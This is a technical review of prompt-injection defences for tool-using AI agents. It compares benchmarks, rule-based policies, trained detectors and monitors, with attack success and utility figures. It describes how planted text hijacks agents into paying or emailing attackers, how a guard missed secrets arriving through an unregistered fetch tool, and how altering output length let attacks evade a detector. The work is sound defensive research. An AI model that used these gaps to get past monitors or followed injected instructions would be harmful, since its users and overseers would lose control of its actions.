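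So few attacks succeeded against these newer models that their results can't show whether a defence lets attacks through. But the over-blocking was not limited to GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of tasks without a defence, 28.3% with DRIFT, 16.7% with Progent and none with the tool filter. On GPT-5.1, DRIFT reduced utility from 61.7% to 1.7%. Against this attack, adding one of these defences to a newer model would have prevented most of the agent's work for very little extra security.

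Researchers still use the template. *Heads of Security* (2026), for example, used it on both benchmarks in October. Some newer models are also vulnerable to injections. In *RAISED* (2026), a Gemma model protected by prompt sandwiching had an attack success rate of 34.1% on AgentDojo and 56.1% on AgentDyn. For a Nemotron model, the rates were 6.3% and 11.9%. These are raw rates, not changes from an undefended baseline.

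### Six suites and two kinds of attack

Another weakness of a fixed attack is that a defence may recognise its wording. *AutoDojo* therefore generates new attacks for each defended agent. A language model writes an injection, receives only its success rate, and tries again, for six rounds per target. The tests cover Banking, Slack and Travel from AgentDojo and all three AgentDyn suites. They leave out AgentDojo's workspace suite because in 52.9% of its cases the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

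These results allow a better before-and-after comparison than AgentDyn's own because the same models ran on both benchmarks. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, with utility measured when there was no attack.

| Defence | Utility: AgentDojo → AgentDyn (%) | ASR, standard attack: AgentDojo → AgentDyn (%) | ASR, generated attacks: AgentDojo → AgentDyn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 → 46.7 | 58.6 → 51.1 | 52.4 → 59.1 |
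| Reminder | 68.4 → 40.0 | 39.3 → 37.5 | 40.4 → 51.1 |
| Spotlighting | 59.6 → 36.7 | 51.7 → 48.2 | 46.8 → 55.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 63.2 → 41.7 | 54.2 → 45.9 | 49.4 → 53.8 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 → 41.7 | 12.6 → 21.4 | 33.4 → 36.6 |
| PIGuard | 43.9 → 25.0 | 0.0 → 6.6 | 28.0 → 14.8 |
| ProtectAI | 47.4 → 1.7 | 7.2 → 8.2 | 15.4 → 19.1 |
| Progent | 63.2 → 6.7 | 8.2 → 15.2 | 7.7 → 12.7 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 → 18.3 | 2.6 → 3.6 | 6.4 → 7.7 |
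| ROPE | 59.6 → 43.3 | 6.4 → 2.1 | 4.4 → 2.9 |

Reminder adds a sentence to each tool result telling the agent not to obey instructions in that result. DataFilter is a language model trained to delete planted instructions. ROPE blocks a tool call if the value of a sensitive argument came from untrusted content and not from the user.

The undefended agent lost 20 points of utility between AgentDojo and AgentDyn, so only a loss beyond that can be attributed to a defence. Progent lowered utility by 3.5 points on AgentDojo and by 40 on AgentDyn. The standard attack also succeeded more often against Progent on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo, although it succeeded less often against the undefended agent. In the Daily Life suite, the agent with Progent completed one of the 20 tasks, while 31% of standard attacks succeeded, compared with 80% without a defence. A defence can therefore block tools that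 the user needs and still permit some that the attacker needs.

DataFilter mainly got worse at blocking attacks on the new suites. Its ASR under the standard attack rose from 12.6% to 21.4%, while its utility loss grew only from about 2 points to 5.

Whether PIGuard did better on the older or the newer suites depended on the attack. Under the standard attack, its ASR was lower on the older AgentDojo suites than on the newer AgentDyn ones, but under generated attacks it was almost twice as high on AgentDojo. A tester who used only the standard attack would have thought PIGuard stopped every attack on AgentDojo and let a few through on AgentDyn.

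Generated attacks do not always beat the standard one. AutoDojo requires every reported injection to be new, even when an existing one worked better, and blunt commands tend to do well against weak defences. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the better guide. For Progent and DRIFT, even the higher rate may be too low, because the search ran against a cheaper helper model than the one in the final tests.

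### PIGuard from suite to suite

The benchmark averages conceal large differences. These are the results for PIGuard on the same GPT-4o-mini agent in each suite.

| Suite | Utility, no attack: undefended → PIGuard (%) | ASR with PIGuard, standard attack (%) | ASR, generated attacks: undefended → PIGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 56.3 → 56.3 | 0.0 | 67.4 → 56.3 |
| Slack | 76.2 → 52.4 | 0.0 | 55.2 → 15.2 |
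| Travel | 65.0 → 25.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 → 8.6 |
| GitHub | 65.0 → 30.0 | 0.0 | 42.8 → 11.7 |
| Shopping | 35.0 → 40.0 | 0.0 | 40.6 → 13.3 |
| Daily Life | 40.0 → 5.0 | 18.5 | 90.5 → 19.0 |

In Banking, PIGuard stopped every standard attack without reducing utility, but more than half of the generated attacks succeeded. In Daily Life, it blocked most of the generated attacks, but the agent completed only one task in 20. PIGuard did best in Shopping, where it greatly reduced ASR without reducing utility (the apparent gain in utility is one task). *AutoDojo* reports single runs without confidence intervals, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between Banking and the other suites is too large to dismiss for that reason.

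How a developer installs a detector can matter as much as the suite. In AgentDyn's tests, PromptGuard2 discarded whole tool results, while in AutoDojo's it scored each sentence and removed only those it flagged. On GPT-4o-mini in the GitHub suite, the standard attack succeeded 0% of the time with the first setup and 44.4% with the second, compared with 41.1% without a defence in both studies. However, with the first setup the agent completed only 3.9% of the user's tasks under attack. Anyone comparing PromptGuard2 across papers could mistake the difference in attack success for an effect of new tools.

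The wording of users' requests also varies between suites. AutoDojo sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. On the AgentDojo suites, the standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases where the request stated the action and all its details, such as a change to a given address. The attack succeeded in 63.9% of cases where the request stated the action but left details to be found, such as paying the bill in a file, and in 87.5% where it left the choice of action to outside content, such as doing everything on a to-do list.

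Only 4 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks in this test were of the least specific kind, compared with 12 of AgentDyn's 60. A defence could therefore face a harder mix of tasks on AgentDyn even if every tool were the same. Daily Life is an exception to the pattern, with undefended attack rates above 66% for all three kinds of request. AutoDojo suggests that agents in that suite make similar tool calls whatever the request, and so meet the planted text about equally often.

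Generated attacks can also get past defences on newer models that mostly resist the standard attack. On the AgentDojo suites, DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence completed 89.5% of tasks, and the standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Adding PIGuard cut that rate to zero but also reduced task completion by over a third, to 54.4%. Generated attacks, found with a modest search, still succeeded against the protected agent 8.2% of the time, more often than the standard attack had against the unprotected one.

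### Defences that came later

A defence can still balance security and utility on the new suites. ROPE lowered GPT-4o-mini's utility on AgentDyn by only 3.4 points and kept the ASR below 3% under both kinds of attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lowered utility more, from 36.7% to 25.0%, but cut the ASR from about 50% to under 2%. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that let through none of the standard attacks on AgentDyn, with utility of 48.3%. The paper compares the monitor with other defences using scores taken directly from Li and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm those scores.

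These defences appeared after AgentDyn, so their developers could have studied its tasks while building them. Their scores are therefore weaker evidence of transfer than a similar score from one of the original ten would have been. *CoER* (2026), which presents another later defence, reports a lower ASR in all seven suites under the standard attack, but cautions that this does not establish that the defence would work against other attack templates or in new domains.

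## What does it take to carry hand-written tool policies to a new suite?

Progent completed only four of AgentDyn's 60 tasks when it used rules that a language model wrote for each request. People can instead write the rules once per suite, after studying its tools and data. Sequeira and Iqbal did this to compare Progent with their own defence, Agent-Sentry, on the four AgentDojo suites and the three AgentDyn ones. With these hand-written rules, Progent allowed 93.7% of legitimate runs and blocked 88.4% of attacks.

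### Porting Progent

For the AgentDojo suites, Sequeira and Iqbal used policies released with Progent. That release didn't cover GitHub, Daily Life or Shopping, so they wrote those three policies by hand. Yu, Kim and Choi also reran Progent, and report in *NOMOS* (2026) that Progent's public repository contains no hand-written policy files. The two groups may have used different versions, but anyone repeating the port might have to write all seven policies.

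Each policy restricts which tools the agent may call and which values it may pass to them. The tools' definitions are enough to write the restrictions on tools, but to write the restrictions on values, someone has to inspect the data in the simulated accounts and list what to permit and forbid. The 93.7% is therefore what carefully adapted policies can achieve when the people writing them can inspect the test suite beforehand. A company that connects a new tool can read the tool's definition, but it can't list every address or account number that will later appear in the data.

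The new policies worked fairly well. The port appears to have blocked every attack in Banking, Slack and Workspace, between 86% and 89% in the three AgentDyn suites, and only 60.3% in Travel. If so, the lowest rate was in a suite that came with a ready-made policy.

### Why Progent did so much worse in AgentDyn's own test

AgentDyn measures utility by running the agent live with the defence switched on and counting completed tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal instead recorded agents running with no defence, then replayed the recorded tool calls to Progent one at a time. They kept a run only if the agent had completed the user's task or, in an attacked run, carried out the attacker's goal. They define utility as the share of successful legitimate runs in which Progent refused no calls, so a task that the undefended agent fails never counts against the defence.

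This difference explains only part of the gap. In AgentDyn's test, only about an eighth of GPT-4o's successes survived when Progent was switched on, compared with about 95% of the successful runs on the same three suites in the replay.

The source of the policies probably matters more. The ported policies stayed fixed during a run, so errors couldn't build up as they did in AgentDyn's test, and the people who wrote them could check what the suite contained. The agents also differed, since most of the recordings came from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A live run of the hand-written policies on AgentDyn would distinguish between these explanations.

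Replay also affects the security score. Sequeira and Iqbal count an attack as blocked if the defence refuses any call up to and including the injected one. A policy that wrongly refuses a legitimate call before the injected one is therefore counted as having blocked the attack.

CaMeL replaces the agent's whole way of choosing tool calls, so they couldn't replay recordings through it and ran it live instead. It stopped 99.3% of attacks and preserved 31.0% of legitimate runs. The preserved runs were all in the AgentDojo suites, with none in GitHub, Daily Life or Shopping, as in AgentDyn's own test. They attribute this to CaMeL's planner, which couldn't turn those tasks into a complete program. Missing policies are therefore a less likely explanation for the zero, but still a possible one.

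### One address in two roles

AgentDojo and AgentDyn have few user tasks, so Sequeira and Iqbal had a language model write 757 more for the same seven agents, along with 3,734 rewordings. The tools, the data and the attackers' goals stayed the same. Sequeira and Iqbal recorded 3,299 successful legitimate runs and 2,081 successful attacks. Even after they updated Progent's lists of values using the new legitimate runs, Progent allowed only 69.2% of those runs and blocked 97.7% of attacks.

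They illustrate the problem with a contact called Lily White in the Workspace suite. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to email Lily. In others, the user asks the agent only to delete a calendar event, but planted text tells it to send Lily a message the attacker wrote. If Progent's list includes Lily's address, the attacker's message goes out, but if the list omits it, the agent can't email Lily when the user asks.

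Agent-Sentry checks where the address came from. In the attacked run, it came from a tool result that an outsider could have written, so neither the classifier nor the list of known values approves the call. The call then goes to a language model, which blocks it because the user never asked to email anyone.

The example is a fair objection to a fixed list of values, but less so to Progent's usual per-request rules, since rules for deleting a calendar event would not need to permit email. Fixed policies can't distinguish between requests in this way.

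The next table gives the share of legitimate runs allowed, then the share of attacks blocked. The Agent-Sentry figures are for the version with a trained classifier.

| Suite | Progent, new requests (%) | Agent-Sentry, new requests (%) | Agent-Sentry, original requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 89.8 / 100.0 | 97.9 / 98.7 | 77.8 / 91.9 |
| Slack | 81.0 / 100.0 | 97.0 / 99.7 | 63.2 / 90.0 |
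| Travel | 9.0 / 97.0 | 97.5 / 99.4 | 83.3 / 85.7 |
| Workspace | 38.9 / 96.8 | 99.4 / 95.8 | 73.7 / 98.5 |
| GitHub | 84.9 / 91.5 | 91.8 / 95.8 | 53.9 / 84.1 |
| Daily Life | 96.7 / 100.0 | 97.5 / 97.8 | 53.3 / 97.2 |
| Shopping | 84.1 / 86.0 | 93.7 / 90.3 | 45.5 / 89.1 |
| Overall | 69.2 / 97.7 | 96.4 / 96.8 | 64.4 / 90.9 |

Progent lost most of its utility in Travel and Workspace, two of the older suites, but allowed at least 84% of legitimate runs in the three suites with newly written policies. Unfamiliar tools can't explain this difference, because the policies covered every tool and only the requests had changed.

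The Travel results also show that a high block rate can be poor evidence that a policy stops injected calls. Progent refused at least one call in 91% of legitimate Travel runs. Many of the attacked runs probably contained a similar legitimate call before the injected one, and refusing that call would have been enough to count the attack as blocked.

### The same tools with a different style of request

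Agent-Sentry did much better than Progent on the new requests, but its classifier had been trained on runs of the same kind. Sequeira and Iqbal then trained the classifier on all the new requests and tested it on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn requests. It allowed 64.4% of legitimate runs, down from 96.4%, and blocked 90.9% of attacks, down from 96.8%.

They give two reasons. The first is that the original requests leave more for the agent to look up. In the bill-paying task, for example, the account number, the amount and the reference all come from a file. Most of the new requests state at least one sensitive detail, such as the account number. A classifier trained on the new requests learns that legitimate payments usually go to an account the user has typed, so a payment whose details all come from a file looks like an injection. The second is that the original tasks include sequences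 of tools that the training runs lacked.

Agent-Sentry also has a version that replaces the trained classifier with combinations of 11 hand-written checks, chosen automatically from labelled runs. This version's utility fell less, from 89.3% to 79.1%. Choosing the combinations from the original requests instead raised utility on other original requests to 87.1%, so most of the loss probably came from the mismatch between the two sets. The trained version recovered only to 69.1%, because the original tasks supply too few legitimate runs to train it well. The small number of legitimate runs also makes the suite figures rough. Shopping has only 11, so one run changes its score by nine points.

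GitHub and Shopping were among Agent-Sentry's weaker suites even on the new requests. Legitimate work there often depends on details from text that outsiders can write, such as a bug report or a product listing. The judge gets only a short extract of that text, which is sometimes too little to tell a genuine detail from a planted one.

Runs from all seven agents were in the training data, so none of these tests held out a suite or tested the claim that Agent-Sentry extends to new tools without re-engineering. Agent-Sentry also has a hand-written list of 21 sensitive argument names, including `recipient`, `iban`, `ssh_key` and `discount_code`. If a new payment tool had a payee argument named `beneficiary`, the classifier's counts of sensitive arguments would miss it until someone added the name to the list. In the version with hand-written checks, a call that matches none of the chosen combinations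 is allowed.

### A guard that missed one source

In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different team from AgentDyn's, give a clear example of a leak through an unlisted source. Their test had no attacker. They put fake passwords and keys in files, databases and web pages, then gave agents ordinary office tasks such as writing a status report. A run counted as unsafe if a fake secret later appeared in something the agent tried to write elsewhere, such as a new file.

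The agents used eight sets of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside software. Li, Sun and colleagues sorted the risky tasks into nine mechanisms by where the data started and where it could end up. For example, secrets move from a database into a file in one mechanism and from a web page into local storage in another.

Another guard tracks sensitive values from registered sources and blocks any write that contains one. With the guard on, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed on no secrets in eight of the nine mechanisms. In the web-page mechanism, it still passed on secrets in 18 of 39 runs (46.2%). The agent could read web pages with either a browser or a simpler fetch tool, but the guard had never registered the fetch tool's output as a source. It therefore didn't track secrets that arrived through the fetch tool, and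 didn't block the agent from writing them to a file.

This gap barely shows in the average. The unsafe rate was 4.7% across all 387 guarded runs, which include some control tasks, and 40.1% in the runs without the guard.

These figures replace claims that Li, Sun and colleagues have withdrawn. Their submitted manuscript reported that unsafe writes fell to zero for four of five models in a simulation of the guard on recorded runs. They later found nothing in their data or code that could reproduce those results. Their current evidence comes from live runs with a single model.

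The fall from 40.1% to 4.7% is also a poor estimate of the guard's effect, because the two sets of runs were about three months apart and the task wording differed in 345 of the 387 pairs. A smaller test on the web-page mechanism used identical wording and ran both sets on the same day. The unsafe rate fell from 79.5% to 51.3%, while task success stayed about the same (76.9% without the guard, 79.5% with it). That test also found a partial leak, but it doesn't show how much of the leak came through the fetch tool.

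These figures were measured without an attacker, so they are not attack success rates. They count only exact copies of a secret, or of a long enough piece of one, so they would miss a secret the agent reworded or encoded. These agents used the unregistered tool by chance, but an attacker could look for it, so the gap could matter more under attack.

### NOMOS and the unpaid bill

NOMOS is meant to reduce the work of writing rules. A person writes a policy in ordinary language, and a language model turns the policy's sentences into candidate rules, each linking one or more tools to a condition from a fixed list. Ordinary software discards or repairs rules that can't work with the tools they name. The remaining rules then check each tool call without a language model.

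AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page of them for each suite. The banking page produced three rules. The agent may send money only to payees the user has named or who appear in the transaction history, take a new password only from the user, and make changes only when the user has asked for them.

Without a defence, attacks on an agent using the open model gemma-4-26B succeeded in 46.5% of banking runs. With NOMOS, they succeeded in none of 288 runs. The agent tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of those runs and NOMOS refused it every time, so the zero isn't due to a weak or unusually cautious agent. In eight runs, however, planted text led the agent to pay someone already in the transaction history, which the policy permits and AgentDojo doesn't count as a successful attack.

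Utility without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. The refused actions included a legitimate bill payment, which was blocked because the payee's account number appeared only in the file with the bill.

Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on the banking tasks with the same model, and had the model write the rules. Attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time, and three of the successes were in the task with the bill. The request in that task names the file but not the account, so rules based on the request couldn't specify who should receive the money, and the attacker's account number got through. Progent let attacks through on this task and NOMOS over-blocked it because neither could tell the genuine account number in the file from a planted one.

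### How the cost of NOMOS varies by suite

NOMOS stopped most attacks in all four suites, but its effect on legitimate work varied widely.

| Suite | ASR: undefended → NOMOS (%) | Utility, no attack: undefended → NOMOS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0 → 3.6 | 75.0 → 70.0 |
| Banking | 46.5 → 0.0 | 79.2 → 70.8 |
| Workspace | 7.3 → 0.0 | 87.5 → 65.0 |
| Slack | 70.5 → 0.0 | 90.5 → 14.3 |

The Travel and Banking losses are small enough to be chance, given how few tasks those suites have, but the 76-point loss on Slack is too large for that. Yu and colleagues attribute the differences between suites to how often a legitimate task requires the agent to act on something it found by reading. Most of their rules check whether the user named the target of an action, such as the person to invite or the page to open. In Slack the agent often has to find the target itself, such as the email address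 of a new colleague it must invite. An attacker's target also comes from text the agent has read, so these rules can't distinguish it from a legitimate target that the agent had to find.

Four of the five successful attacks in Travel only required the agent to recommend a hotel in its answer, which involves no tool call that NOMOS could refuse. In the fifth, the agent created a calendar event. The written policy required the user to have asked for that event, but the rule checked only whether the user had asked for any change, and this user's request for an email satisfied it.

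### A rule that never ran

The rules for Slack, Travel and Workspace initially had the singular-and-plural problem from the earlier `send_money` example. One condition written for banking looks up an argument called `recipient` and forbids the call if the recipient is unknown. The language model linked this condition to several tools with no such argument, including an email tool whose argument is named `recipients`. Because the condition found no `recipient` to check, it allowed the call.

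In Workspace, five of the six links between a rule and a tool were inactive in this way. Attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with the defence and 7.3% without it, and utility was 87.5% in both cases. Utility didn't fall because the defence was doing almost nothing, so someone who looked only at utility would have wrongly judged it excellent.

Yu and colleagues added a check that compares the arguments a condition reads with those a tool accepts. It needs no test runs, so it can catch a mismatch before anyone uses the rules. Where possible, it replaces the inactive condition with a broader one that covers any argument naming a target.

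In Slack this repair was the only difference between two sets of rules, so its effect is easy to see. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 runs to none, but the agent went from completing 12 of the 21 user tasks to completing three. The repair closed the leak and caused more than half of the over-blocking. (In Travel and Workspace, the language model also wrote the rules afresh between the two tests, so some of the change there could be due to chance.)

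Moving NOMOS beyond banking therefore took three new pages of policy, two new conditions and the check on argument names. Without the new conditions, 18.1% of attacks on Slack succeeded. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed these additions with the three suites in mind, and that several sentences in the policies mention things that AgentDojo's attackers target. The three suites were therefore not held-out tests, and a fifth suite might need further additions.

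Changing the agent's model was much easier. The same three banking rules, with no edits, reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3.3-70B from 44.1% to zero. The rules depend on tool calls and what the user has typed, which have the same form whichever model is running.

### When few interruptions are not reassuring

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested an agent called OpenClaw on a real server, with working test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Without an added defence, the attack success rate ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% across five models. They then added a filter on what the agent reads and rules on its tool calls. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the combination stopped every attack before it reached its goal, either by blocking a tool call or by sending it to a person for approval.

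Zhao and colleagues say they tailored this defence to their own benchmark and warn against treating it as general protection. They also tested it on ordinary work, where it interrupted about nine of 899 tool calls (1.00%). That is a good result if the rules checked most of those calls and found them harmless. But if many of the calls went to tools that no rule covered, and the software let those calls run, the rate would have been low however good the rules were. A reader would need to know how many of the 899 calls the rules checked to tell which explanation is right.

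## What happens to trained detectors when the tools are new?

A trained detector, such as Agent-Sentry's classifier, learns from recorded runs which patterns of tool calls tend to accompany an attack, so nobody has to write rules for it. But it also scores runs that use tools absent from those recordings, and someone has to test whether those scores still help identify attacks.

Abbasi and colleagues tested trained detectors on new tools in October 2026. Detectors that used tool names beat one that ignored them when the tools were familiar, but did worse than it once about half of the calls went to new tools. These detectors score a run after it has finished and send suspicious runs to an analyst, so a false alarm takes up the analyst's time but doesn't interrupt the user. If a company used the same scores to stop its agents, false alarms would cause over-blocking.

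### Counting calls to familiar tools

V is the set of tools that appear in the harmless training runs. Tool coverage, κ, is a ratio of two counts.

```
      sum over test runs of (calls whose tool is in V)
κ  =  ------------------------------------------------
      sum over test runs of (all calls)
```

Suppose V contains only payment and Slack tools, and the test set has two runs. The first makes eight calls, all to tools in V. The second makes two calls, both to a new calendar tool. Coverage is (8 + 0) / (8 + 2), or 80%. Averaging the runs' coverages, 100% and 0%, would give 50%, because that method counts both runs equally regardless of length. A test set can therefore have high coverage and still contain runs in which every tool is new to the detector.

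### The training runs and the detectors

The training runs came from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a synthetic benchmark of 12,536 runs written by a language model. In 5,536 of them, an agent is hijacked. The rest are 4,000 ordinary runs, 1,500 in which the agent resists an injection, and 1,500 "hard negatives", which are harmless but contain something that resembles an attack. The runs cover five domains (email, banking, web, coding and medicine) with 103 tools between them. No tool appears in more than one domain, so a detector tested on a held-out domain has seen none of that domain's tools in training.

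Abbasi and colleagues' simplest detector uses ten facts about a run that don't name any tool, such as the number of tool calls and the length of the tools' outputs. The combined detector adds a count of calls to each known tool. The sequence detector, a small neural network, uses the tool names in order and the same ten facts. Two more detectors use the full text of every step, one as word frequencies and the other as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning.

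The last detector, AlignmentCheck, was not trained on these data. It is a prompt from Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025) that asks a language model whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The model receives the user's request, the tool names and the arguments, but not the tools' outputs, because text planted there could hijack the model as well as the agent.

The table gives each detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The middle column shows results for the same test runs as the first column, with every tool name hidden.

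| Detector | Familiar tools | Same runs, names hidden | Held-out domains (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.792 to 0.896 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.739 to 0.862 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.639 to 0.736 |
| Sequence, trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.747 to 0.870 |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | not reported | 0.904 to 0.959 |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | not reported | 0.980 to 0.996 |
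| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.765 | 0.829 to 0.925 |

### New tasks are not always new tools

Before removing any tools, Abbasi and colleagues held out 35 of the benchmark's tasks, which made no clear difference to any detector. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) had earlier reported a much worse result for the MCPShield detector. With tool names and the other inputs already mentioned, the detector's AUROC was 0.898 when training and test runs shared tasks, but 0.640 when the test tasks were new. The AUROC of a version that also read the content of the calls fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

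The two results are compatible. In Zavrak's data, different tasks use different tools, so a detector can learn which tools the attacked tasks use. In AgentDrift, all tasks in a domain share the same tools, and coverage stays at 100% when tasks are held out. A test on new tasks may therefore not measure how a detector handles new tools, and only the coverage figure shows whether it does.

### Where the rankings cross

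Abbasi and colleagues hid a random share of the tool names at test time to lower coverage without changing anything else. At full coverage, the sequence detector ranked runs best, followed by the combined detector and then the behavioural one. The sequence detector lost its lead over the combined one somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage. At 48%, the combined detector scored 0.825, about the same as the behavioural detector, which scored 0.830 at every coverage level. With every name hidden, the original order was reversed.

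The order was the same when whole domains were held out. The combined detector did worse than the behavioural one in all five domains, and the sequence detector did worse than the combined one in all five. Abbasi and colleagues counted a result as a reversal only if the detector that did worse had also held a clear lead on familiar tools. By that rule, the combined and behavioural detectors reversed in three domains, and the sequence and combined detectors reversed in four.

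The combined detector ranks runs with no known tools worse than a detector trained on the ten behavioural facts alone. The tool counts carry no information for these runs, so only the weights for the behavioural facts affect their order, and the combined detector learned those weights while it could also use the counts. The fixed amount added to its score when a run has no known tools doesn't affect the ranking, because it is the same for every such run.

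The sequence detector's problem is that its input for unknown tools was never trained. In held-out domains, that input raised the scores of harmless runs so much that the estimated odds of an attack increased several hundredfold.

Both problems have a simple fix called dropout, which hides some inputs during training so that the detector learns to work without them. For the sequence detector, Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name with the unknown-tool marker 20% of the time. The detector then no longer fell clearly below the combined detector in any held-out domain, and it did no worse on familiar tools. For the combined detector, they added a second copy of the training data with the tool counts set to zero, which brought it to within 0.015 of the behavioural detector in every domain.

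Dropout keeps unfamiliar names from doing much harm, but it can't make them informative. Even with dropout, both detectors scored slightly below the behavioural one in all five held-out domains.

### Thresholds fail too

A detector needs a threshold to turn its scores into alerts. Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold where the detector flagged 80% of the attacks in its training data, then kept it fixed. The sequence detector raised false alarms on 4.5% of harmless runs with familiar tools and on 73.7% with every name hidden. The combined detector's rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. With dropout, the sequence detector's rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

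In held-out domains, whether the sequence detector raised too many alerts or too few could depend on chance. Abbasi and colleagues trained it several times from different random starting points. Every copy's threshold failed in every new domain, but copies sometimes erred in opposite directions in the same domain. A developer who trained only one copy might wrongly conclude that the design itself tends to over-alert, or that it tends to miss attacks.

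Thresholds also failed for the step-embedding detector, which has no untrained inputs because it treats a new tool's name as ordinary text. It still ranked runs well in new domains, but at its old threshold it caught only 34.5% of attacks in banking and 62.0% in email. In the other three domains, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%. Dropout on tool names wouldn't fix this, because the change of domain, not a missing name, had shifted the scores.

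A developer could choose a new threshold using local runs, but this is hard because nobody has labelled those runs as attacked or harmless. Abbasi and colleagues set thresholds on 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain, so that each detector raised alerts as often as before. The combined detector's average false-alarm rate was then between 22% and 31%, still above its rate on familiar tools. The sequence detector caught only 12% to 27% of attacks when attacks were rare.

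Much of what the behavioural detector learned was the length of the tools' outputs, which an attacker can influence, so it may be less safe than the earlier results suggest. When Abbasi and colleagues changed that length in attacked runs, the share of attacks that the combined detector caught fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't test whether the altered injections would still have worked on an agent. Attacked runs tended to have shorter outputs in AgentDrift but slightly longer ones in AgentDojo, so the detectors had probably learned a pattern specific to the model that wrote AgentDrift.

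The evidence for the reversal comes mainly from AgentDrift, where the runs are synthetic and the domains share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one suite at a time in AgentDojo, the combined detector did not consistently fall behind the behavioural one. The mechanism should affect any detector with untrained inputs, but the crossing point near 50% was measured on only one benchmark, so developers can't rely on it as a general safety limit.

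### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Few researchers have tested trained detectors on a second benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven published evaluations and found that six included no such test and the other five included only a partial one. None of the eleven kept every tool in the test out of the training data.

Detectors trained on AgentDrift were tested on recorded AgentDojo runs by five models. The recordings included 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 without an attack. Only 7 of the 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift, and coverage was 7.5%.

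None of the five trained detectors did better than chance on new tools, with AUROCs between 0.473 and 0.520. At its old threshold, the combined detector flagged 22.5% of hijacked runs and 22.4% of harmless ones. The same designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on other user tasks within AgentDojo, so the task wasn't impossible.

The 0.996 came from the word-frequency detector, which had mostly learned to recognise AgentDojo's attack text. Five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones, and searching for them gives an AUROC of 0.998. They also appear in 94.7% of the runs where the attack failed, so they show that an injection was present but not whether the agent obeyed it. AgentDrift also contains text that helps distinguish attacked runs from ordinary ones. For example, the token "2026" occurs in about three quarters of its ordinary training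 runs and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones.

These giveaways matter for deciding whether new tools caused the drop in scores. The word-frequency detector scored at least 0.980 in every held-out AgentDrift domain, where all the tools were new, but only 0.520 on AgentDojo, where a few were familiar. For this detector, at least, the change of benchmark caused the drop, not the change of tools. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, attacks, the models that produced the runs and what counts as a hijack, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

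### A monitor that transfers but raises too many alarms

AlignmentCheck, which had no training on either benchmark, reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the AgentDojo runs when it used Llama 3.3 70B. It doesn't see the planted phrases, because it doesn't read tool outputs. But it depends on what tool names mean, and its AUROC on AgentDrift fell by 0.091 when Abbasi and colleagues hid the names. The AgentDojo score may somewhat overstate its performance, since Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo.

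A monitor that ranks runs well can still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. In the AgentDojo recordings, the monitor flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones. Suppose a company audits 1,000 runs and 2% of them are hijacked. The monitor would flag 18 of the 20 hijacked runs and about 170 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of roughly 188 alerts would be correct, which is a precision of 9.6%.

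AUROC doesn't show how low precision falls when attacks are rare, because it measures how often a detector scores a hijacked run above a harmless one, regardless of how common each is. The combined detector also had low precision on its own benchmark, where all the tools were familiar. Its AUROC there was 0.879, but its precision was 7.6% at a 2% attack rate.

Switching to Claude Sonnet 5.5 helped on only one benchmark. The monitor flagged 3.8% of the harmless AgentDojo runs, and its precision at the same attack rate rose to 32.0% (95% interval from 20% to 59%). On AgentDrift, where more than a quarter of the harmless test runs were hard negatives, its precision was 5.4%. A company whose agents often handle content that resembles an attack could expect precision closer to 5.4%.

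### How far tool names alone can go

Another October study, *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), tested how much of a good score could come from memorising tool names. It used 1,220 steps from AgentDojo runs, 352 of them labelled unsafe. The steps come from TS-Bench, a benchmark for guards that judge each tool call before it runs. *ToolSafe* (2026) introduced both TS-Bench and a trained guard, TS-Guard.

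Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that stores the usual label of each tool in the training data. It doesn't use the request, the arguments or anything the agent has read. If a tool isn't in the table, the lookup gives it the most common label overall, which was "safe". The table is a point of comparison, not a proposed defence. A detector that scores no better than the table may have learned little more than the tools' names.

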